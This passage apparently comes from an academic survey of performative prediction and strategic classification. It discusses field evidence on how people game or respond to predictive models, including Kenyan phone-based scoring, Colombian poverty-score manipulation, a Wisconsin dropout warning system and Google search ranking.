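If everyone found it equally easy to change their behaviour, doing so would not make the predictions less accurate. Suppose a rule pays 1 cent per text and everyone sends 20 more. Every payment rises by 20 cents, so the researchers can lower the base payment by that amount. If half the people send 40 more texts and the other half send no more than usual, the average rise is the same, but no single change in the base payment can correct for both groups. The number of texts then reflects willingness to game the rule as well as income. In Kenya, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th. Björkegren and colleagues report that much of the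 robust rule's correction came from allowing for such differences.

For income, the robust rule cut the penalty per text sent from 0.395 to 0.107 cents, because texts are easy to change, but reduced the payment per call only from 0.625 to 0.542 cents. The next table shows the typical error in the payments (the root mean squared error), averaged over all targets.

| | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
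|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. An institution that switched to the robust rule when it disclosed would limit the rise to 9.3%, from $3.78 to $4.13 (about 8% in the 2020 version of the paper). Disclosing the robust rule raised its error by 11%. When both rules were disclosed, the robust rule had a significantly lower error across all targets, but for income alone the difference was 19 cents, which could easily be due to chance.

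The response model was more useful for choosing a rule than for forecasting the error from a bad one. It predicted an error of $4.02 for the disclosed robust rule, close to the actual $4.13. For the disclosed standard rule, it predicted $7.78, far above the actual $4.64. An institution relying on these forecasts would have greatly overestimated the loss from disclosing its existing rule.

Björkegren and colleagues also simulated repeated retraining with the measured costs. After about four rounds, retraining did nearly as well as the robust rule, but further rounds made it worse. For intelligence, the retrained rule eventually did worse than the original rule.

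Measuring costs this way takes months of payments, so the researchers also tried asking 171 people, some academics and some American online workers, to predict how Kenyans would change their phone use. The costs implied by these predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, though, rules based on the implied costs did substantially better than the standard rule for one of two targets and about as well for the other.

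### Judging how much each weight matters

In the Kenyan experiment, sliders gave participants a lot of help in turning weights into a decision. Ebrahimi and colleagues, whose theory of misjudged weights appeared in the previous section, tested what people do without that help. In September 2024 they recruited 100 Americans online and asked them to advise a family member applying to college. A bar chart showed, accurately and in full, how an AI system weighed the parts of an application. Participants had ten hours to divide among either two features (the résumé and cover letter) or four (the same two plus an interview and a LinkedIn profile). The weights were either similar or clearly unequal, and each participant saw only one of the four versions.

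The first four hours spent on a feature raised it by 5 points each, the next four by 2.5 each, and any further hours by 1 each. If the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, each of the fifth to eighth hours on the more important feature adds 2.5 × 0.75 = 1.875 to the total score, while a first hour on the other feature adds 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. A ninth hour on the more important feature would add only 0.75. The best way to split ten hours is therefore to spend eight on the more important feature and two on the other. This was also the best split in the study's version with two unequal weights.

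| Features and weights | Participants | Optimal answers | All ten hours on one feature | Is an even split optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, similar | 27 | 21 | 0 | Yes |
| Four, similar | 25 | 14 | 1 | Yes |
| Two, unequal | 24 | 5 | 3 | No |
| Four, unequal | 24 | 1 | 1 | No |

The good results for similar weights are weak evidence that people used the chart, because someone who ignored it and divided the hours evenly would have given an optimal answer in both cases. Only the versions with unequal weights can distinguish people who used the weights from those who did not, and in those versions only 6 of 48 participants found the best plan.

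The others still seem to have noticed which feature mattered most, but they gave it far too little time. With two unequal features, the more important one got about 5.9 hours on average, which was 2.13 hours less than the 8 in the best plan but more than the 5 in an even split. With four unequal features, the most important one got about 3.9 hours, which was 4.11 hours less than the 8 in the best plan but more than the 2.5 in an even split. In both cases, the average allocation was less than a third of the way from an even split to the best plan.

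Ebrahimi and colleagues interpret this as misperception of the weights, in line with their theory. A person who plans correctly but gives the top feature fewer than eight hours must believe it counts for less than twice as much as the next. But a person who read the chart perfectly could make the same mistake by failing to multiply the weights by the points per hour. Some participants may also have disliked neglecting a feature. In the version with four unequal weights, 18 of the 24 spent time on the LinkedIn profile, where every hour was wasted.

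Starting scores also affected how participants divided their time. The résumé started at 40 points and the cover letter at 60, and when the weights were similar, participants who divided their time badly tended to spend too much of it on the résumé. In the version with two unequal weights, the résumé was also the more important feature, so some of the extra time it received may have been a response to its low starting score. If so, participants responded to the weights even less than it appears.

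Participants had little to gain from getting the plan exactly right, because large mistakes in dividing the hours may not change the final score much. With the illustrative weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the best plan adds 25 points to the total, an even split adds 22.5, and 5.9 hours on the main feature adds about 23.6. The task was also hypothetical, and the researchers paid participants for their time, so their pay did not depend on their answers. Because everyone did the task once, the study cannot show whether people would learn from a rejection.

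### Aiming at a threshold

In Kenya, every rewarded action brought a little more money, but when eligibility depends on a cutoff, people need to know where the cutoff is and how to get to the right side of it. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied a Colombian poverty score using data on about 18 million people in urban areas between 1994 and 2003. The score's formula became known partway through that period. Scores ran from 0 for the poorest families to 100, and urban families at or below 47 could get subsidised health insurance. Local governments interviewed households about things such as housing, schooling and income, and a central government computer program calculated the score.

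Sometime after July 1997, the central government gave municipal officials the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. Until then, the distribution of scores had no clear jump at the cutoff of 47. From 1998 there were noticeably more families just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew in the following years. A change in the economy is an unlikely explanation, because Camacho and Conover found no such jump in ordinary household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to cheat.

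Officials seem to have done much of the manipulation, rather than the families they scored. Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others interviewed in the same place and month. Of these, 97% had scores below 47, compared with about half of the people in a national survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. They all had a score of 31, the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker. Families copying their neighbours are very unlikely to have produced this pattern. The jump at 47 was also larger where mayoral elections were closer, which fits the idea that politicians were trading eligibility for votes. Individual families may have lied as well, and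 there were stories of people hiding assets or borrowing children.

The officials apparently used the formula as well as the cutoff. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, they mostly matched the official ones, and the jump at 47 remained. Most cheats had therefore changed answers to produce a qualifying score, which is much easier for someone who knows how many points each answer is worth.

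Even so, the timing does not isolate the effect of the weights. In the early years, many people thought an interview alone was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose before elections. Over time, people learned that they needed a score of 47 or less, at about the same time as knowledge of the formula was spreading. The data include no group of municipalities that learned only the cutoff or only the formula, so they cannot show how much each contributed.

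The suspicious scores also differ from what simple models of strategic classification predict. In those models, every point of change takes effort or money, so an applicant stops exactly at the cutoff, but many of the suspicious scores were well below 47. An official who makes up an answer can make further changes with almost no extra effort, and may find it easiest to reuse one set of answers that works. The cost to the public was large. Björkegren and colleagues' 2020 paper, citing Camacho and Conover, puts the amount of manipulation at the equivalent of 7% of Colombia's national health and social security budget.

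## Tests of whether predictions change outcomes

Few papers on performative prediction observe anyone responding to a model. Most use semi-synthetic experiments, in which researchers take a fixed dataset, often of credit records, and write a rule that changes the records whenever the model changes. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, many papers take this rule from strategic classification, as the founding paper did.

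A simulation can show whether an algorithm works when the assumed response is correct. This is useful because the theorems deal with worst cases. For example, in the founding paper's credit simulation, retraining converged even when the response was much stronger than the theorem covers.

The experiment cannot test the assumed response, because the records contain no actual response to compare it with. Suppose one team makes simulated applicants shift their credit lines in proportion to the weights, and another makes rejected applicants copy another person's credit lines, as in resample-if-rejected. Both teams start from the same file, which contains no evidence for either rule. Even if each team's method works in its own simulation, a lender still doesn't know which rule its applicants follow. Lin and Zrnic set a harder test by making the simulated response differ from the assumed one, but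 they also chose how it differed.

Credit records are also a problematic base distribution because they describe people whom lenders had already scored. The records may therefore contain responses to earlier models, and the simulation then adds another response.

Simulations also make data unrealistically quick to collect. Retraining for 50 rounds takes minutes in a simulator but could take a lender decades. Kehrenberg and colleagues complain that papers often don't make clear whether a method's data are supposed to come from real deployments or from a simulator.

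An alternative is to deploy one model after another and record the data that follow. Testing every combination of three values for each of ten weights would take 59,049 deployments. This approach would also raise ethical concerns and tie the data to one kind of model. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has tried it.

They consider these obstacles much smaller under outcome performativity, where features stay fixed and only outcomes change. Researchers can then compare people who received different predictions, without deploying a new model to the whole population for every data point. A few studies use real data, but Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the datasets are not public.

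### Assigning predictions at random

Comparing outcomes before and after deployment does not isolate a model's effect. If a lender's default rate rises from 5% to 7% after it deploys a model, the cause could be the model, a recession or both. *Partially Performative Prediction* treats such a mixture of causes as the normal case. Comparing people with high and low predictions does not isolate the effect either, because a good model gives different predictions to people whose prospects already differ.

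The test by Gower-Winter and Krempl avoids both problems. For each person, the researcher tosses a coin to choose a prediction of 0 or 1, lets whoever uses the predictions act on it, and records the outcome, which is also 0 or 1. Apart from the prediction, the people assigned 0 and those assigned 1 differ only by chance, and both groups go through the same recession. The researcher can run the test before training any model, while collecting the outcomes needed for training.

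A χ² test then checks whether the outcomes differ by more than chance would explain. (It has the same form as the χ² divergence, but it compares counts.) Suppose each group has 200 people, and the outcome is 1 for 40 people in one group and 60 in the other. If predictions had no effect, we would expect 50 in each. The statistic adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the four possible combinations of prediction and outcome:

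10²/50 + 10²/50 + 10²/150 + 10²/150 ≈ 5.33.

This exceeds 3.841, the critical value for a 5% risk of a false alarm, so the test detects an effect.

Gower-Winter and Krempl also derive how many people the test needs. If the outcome is 1 with probability α₀ after a prediction of 0 and α₁ after a prediction of 1, the number of people per group is

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

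For rates of 0.2 and 0.3, this gives 3.841 × 0.75/0.02 ≈ 144.04, or 145 people per group.

A study of size N would miss the effect about half the time, although they describe N as the minimum needed to detect it. The formula gives the size at which the statistic equals the critical value when both groups have exactly their average outcomes. In a real sample, chance makes the difference between the groups larger or smaller than average about equally often. To detect the effect 80% of the time, the researcher needs (1.96 + 0.84)²/1.96² ≈ 2.04 times as many people, or about 295 per group.

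| Outcome rates | People per group, by the formula | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 41 | 83 |
| 20% and 30% | 145 | 295 |
| 20% and 25% | 536 | 1,095 |
| 20% and 21% | about 12,500 | about 25,600 |

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects that are too small to detect with the number of people available. With 100 people per group and a base rate of 20%, this region includes increases of less than about 12 percentage points. They suggest that deploying a model may be inappropriate if testing enough people would be too costly or unethical and no other method can detect the effect.

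A large sample doesn't help if the effects on different people cancel out. In the earlier tutoring example, tutoring helped struggling pupils exactly as much as it harmed the others. If a coin toss decides who gets tutoring, half of each group graduates, and the test detects no effect. The researcher could test struggling pupils separately, but would have to know to divide the pupils that way. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their test can therefore show that predictions change outcomes but can't rule it out.

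Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset designed to study outcome performativity, so they tried the test on records from ZOZOTOWN, a fashion shopping site. For some visitors, the site had randomly placed recommended items on the left, in the centre or on the right. The researchers dropped the centre items, treated left or right as the prediction, and used clicks as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87).

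The effect size in the men's data was only 0.004, measured by a coefficient whose strength ranges from 0 to 1. The test detected the effect in 52% of random samples of 100,000. The coefficient is this small partly because clicks are rare. If shoppers clicked 0.47% of items in one group and 0.53% in the other, the coefficient would be about 0.004, even though the second rate is 13% higher. The formula would then give a required sample size of about 106,000 items per group.

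All these samples came from one dataset in which the difference was already significant, so the 52% is not the chance that a new experiment would find it. The women's result doesn't prove that position has no effect on women, or that they respond differently from men. The case shows that researchers can run the test on real records, but it gives little evidence about how people respond to a predictive model, because an item's position is not a prediction about the shopper.

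### A dropout warning system in Wisconsin

A cutoff in a deployed system can substitute for random assignment, as in the regression discontinuity design described earlier. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used this design in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* to evaluate an early-warning system that the state launched in 2012. Each year, the system uses more than 40 features to estimate each pupil's chance of graduating on time, and labels the pupil as low, moderate or high risk. The state recommends that schools help high-risk pupils first, but lets the schools decide.

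The study covered about 215,000 pupils who received scores in eighth grade. On-time graduation rates were nearly 97% for those labelled low risk, 83% for moderate risk and under 70% for high risk. The system clearly ranks pupils by risk, but these rates don't show whether the labels helped anyone.

To find the effect of the labels, Perdomo and colleagues used the rule that assigns them. The system adds a margin of about 0.03 to a pupil's score, which is the estimated chance of graduating, and labels the pupil high risk if the result is below 0.785. A pupil with a score of 0.754 is therefore usually labeled high risk, while one with 0.756 is labeled moderate risk. A similar boundary near 0.815 separates moderate from low risk. The researchers took pupils within 0.01 of each boundary, fitted a separate line to the graduation rates on each side, and measured the jump between the lines at the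 boundary.

| Change of label | Pupils near the boundary | Estimated change in graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

An increase of 4.8 points would be a substantial success, about the difference between schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation. But the data are also compatible with no effect. The estimate falls to 2.4 points when the researchers double the range of scores around the boundary and rises to 5.7 when they halve it, and both intervals include zero.

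The results are imprecise partly because few of the 215,000 pupils were near a boundary and partly because the analysis fits a slope on each side. The standard error for the high-risk label is about 3.5 points, compared with about 1.8 for a randomised trial with the same 1,888 pupils. The study would have needed about four times as many pupils near the boundary to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4.8-point effect.

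It is also unclear how many of these schools were using the labels. Perdomo and colleagues included only districts that logged on to the system at least once a year, but the login records begin in 2018, and the pupils whose graduation they could observe by 2021 had received their eighth-grade scores by 2017. If some of these pupils' schools had not yet started using the system, the estimate would understate the labels' effect when schools act on them. But if schools gave high-risk pupils attention that would otherwise have gone to moderate-risk pupils, the jump at the boundary would overstate the gain in total graduations.

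The researchers also tried to estimate the system's effect on graduation from its recorded predictions. They trained one model on pupils' features alone and another on the features plus the system's scores and labels. If the system affected graduation, the second model could be more accurate. Both models had a squared error of 0.052. This method needs variation in the predictions, which came only from the system's yearly retraining.

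This result is very weak evidence against an effect. Suppose a high-risk label adds 5 percentage points. Even if a coin toss had decided every pupil's label, knowing the label would reduce the squared error by only 0.05²/4, or about 0.0006. Yearly retraining changes far fewer labels than a coin toss would, so the two errors would probably match to three decimal places whether or not the labels had any effect.

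Randomised trials of similar systems have randomised whole schools. Perdomo and colleagues describe a 2014 trial by the US Department of Education with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, in which about half the schools adopted an early-warning system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools, but the researchers found no effect on the other outcomes they measured, such as suspensions and low grades. Such a trial also captures any effect on pupils without a high-risk label, but it cannot show which aspect of the system's predictions mattered, because it only compares having a system with not having one.

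### The order of search results

Search engines are easier to study because users click much sooner than students graduate. A search engine predicts which pages a user will find relevant and orders them accordingly. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how much this order affects clicks, without Google's cooperation. They wrote a browser extension that, before the user saw each results page, randomly left it alone, swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements and shopping boxes, or combined hiding with a swap.

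From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 people used the extension and made 56,971 clicks. The researchers removed clicks from each person's first four days and from pages that the extension could not read reliably, which left 45,625. Nearly all the clicks were on Google.

| Position of the result that Google ranked first | Share of clicks it received |
|---|---|
| First | 43% |
| Second | 24% |
| Third | about 16% |

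Moving the top result down one place reduced its clicks by about 44%. The extension chose the arrangement at random, so differences in relevance cannot explain the drop. Relevance still mattered, since Google's first choice got more clicks in the top position than other results did when the extension moved them there.

*Performative Power* (2022) cites an earlier estimate, from observational data, that moving a search advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.48 clicks per 100 displays, an increase of 21%. The direction is the same as for ordinary search results, although people may click on the two for different reasons.

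The Google experiment provides much stronger evidence of an effect than the Wisconsin study, but it tests a narrower claim. The extension changed the order of results, which is a decision based on the search engine's predictions. Many sets of relevance scores would produce the same order, and users never see the scores. The researchers also recruited acquaintances and other people they had contacted personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for all users.

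The experiment also measures only immediate reactions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the arrangement of results in one search does not affect behaviour in later searches, and they kept the changes small to make this plausible. People may click the top result because they have learned that Google usually puts the best page there. The experiment changed the page but left the perceived model largely intact. If Google permanently moved the best page to second place, people might learn to look further down.

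### Comparisons that would separate the candidates

To identify the response statistic, an experimenter must compare models that agree on one summary but differ in some other way. Showing that predictions change outcomes is not enough. If the resulting data differ by more than chance, that summary is not a response statistic. If the data look alike, the summary may be one, but only a precise estimate of the difference can rule out one large enough to matter.

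**Equal predictions but different weights.** This comparison tests whether people respond to the parameters or only to the prediction function. In the model a·b·x, setting (a, b) to (1, 2) or (2, 1) gives everyone the same score. An experimenter could publish one version of the formula in a random half of a set of towns and the other in the rest. If applicants behaved differently in the two groups, they would be reacting to how the formula is written. If both formulas were secret, applicants could not tell them apart, so finding no difference would be unsurprising.

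To test whether applicants respond to a model's parameters rather than its predictions, the two models being compared must give the same score to every possible applicant, not just the current ones. Suppose each current applicant pays rent and phone bills equally punctually. Each then gets the same score from a model that uses only rent payments as from one that uses only phone payments. If the lender publishes the weights, applicants might improve their rent payments under the first model and their phone payments under the second. This would show that they respond to more than their own current prediction, but not that they respond to the parameters, because the two models give different scores to somebody who improves only one kind of payment.

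None of the studies in this section changes a model's parameters while keeping the predictions people see the same. The search experiment does nearly the opposite, since it changes what users see while Google's model stays the same. Experiments that disclose weights also keep the model fixed and change what people know about it. Wisconsin's yearly retraining changes the parameters, and many pupils would get the same label from two successive models. But each model scores a different cohort, and schools see only the scores and labels.

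One test compares two models that have the same aggregate statistics but make different individual predictions. If only the number of flagged pupils affects a state's graduation rate, two models that flag the same number should lead to the same rate. The experimenter has to choose the statistic in advance, because models that flag the same number of pupils may still differ in their accuracy for each group.

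Perdomo and colleagues approximate this comparison with a calculation. They trained one model on all the available features and another only on features of schools and districts, such as average test scores and local incomes. Each model flagged the 11% of pupils with the lowest predicted chance of graduating. Of the pupils flagged by the first model, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of those flagged by the second. The researchers argue that if help raises a flagged pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, using either model would raise the state's graduation rate by the same amount, or 0.11 × 5 = 0.55 points.

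Nobody has deployed the school-based model, so this conclusion depends on help working equally well for both groups of flagged pupils. Pupils flagged by the school-based model had better attendance (91% against 88%) and higher test scores, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest that they might respond better to help. If so, the share of flagged pupils would not be a response statistic. Randomly assigning the two models to different districts would test this.

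To test locality, an experimenter can hold one person's prediction fixed while changing other people's predictions. For example, the experimenter could randomly assign each school a flagging rate of 10% or 20%, then flag that share of its pupils at random. Suppose the graduation rate is 60% without any help. The table shows three possible responses.

| What the outcome depends on | 10% flagged: pupils with a flag | 10% flagged: other pupils | 20% flagged: pupils with a flag | 20% flagged: other pupils |
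|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil's own flag | 70% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| The share of pupils flagged | 62% | 62% | 64% | 64% |
| Both, because each school can help only 10% of its pupils | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |

The second row might describe schools that respond to a large number of flags by improving teaching for everyone. Within a school, pupils with and without a flag graduate at the same rate, so the effect appears only in the comparison between schools. The test by Gower-Winter and Krempl would miss it if it used a coin toss for each pupil in a school.

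Comparing schools requires many more pupils because pupils in the same school tend to have similar outcomes. With 50 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.05 between schoolmates' outcomes, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. Distinguishing rates of 20% and 30% then requires about 1,020 pupils (21 schools) per group instead of 295. The differences in the table are smaller, so detecting them would require even more schools.

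The search experiment comes closest to testing locality, if we treat each search result as the individual. When the extension swapped the first and third results, the second result got more clicks without moving, apparently because the page now above it was less attractive. (The paper's label for this arrangement seems to be off by one, since its explanation fits only this swap.) The clicks a result gets therefore depend on the positions of other results as well as its own.

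Shopping boxes and advertisements had a similar effect. On pages where Google would normally show a shopping box, the top result got 23% fewer clicks with the box than without it, and 44% fewer with both the box and advertisements. This comparison is harder to interpret, because a box above the results also pushes them down the screen. It also uses much less data, since these pages accounted for only 3.2% of clicks, or about 1,500.

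Whether these findings count against locality depends on what the predictions are about. If each prediction is about a single search result, the outcomes are bound to affect one another, because results on the same page compete for a user's click. If we instead treat the whole search as the individual and the arrangement of the page as its prediction, locality means that one search does not affect the next. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assumed this to run the experiment, so their data cannot test it.
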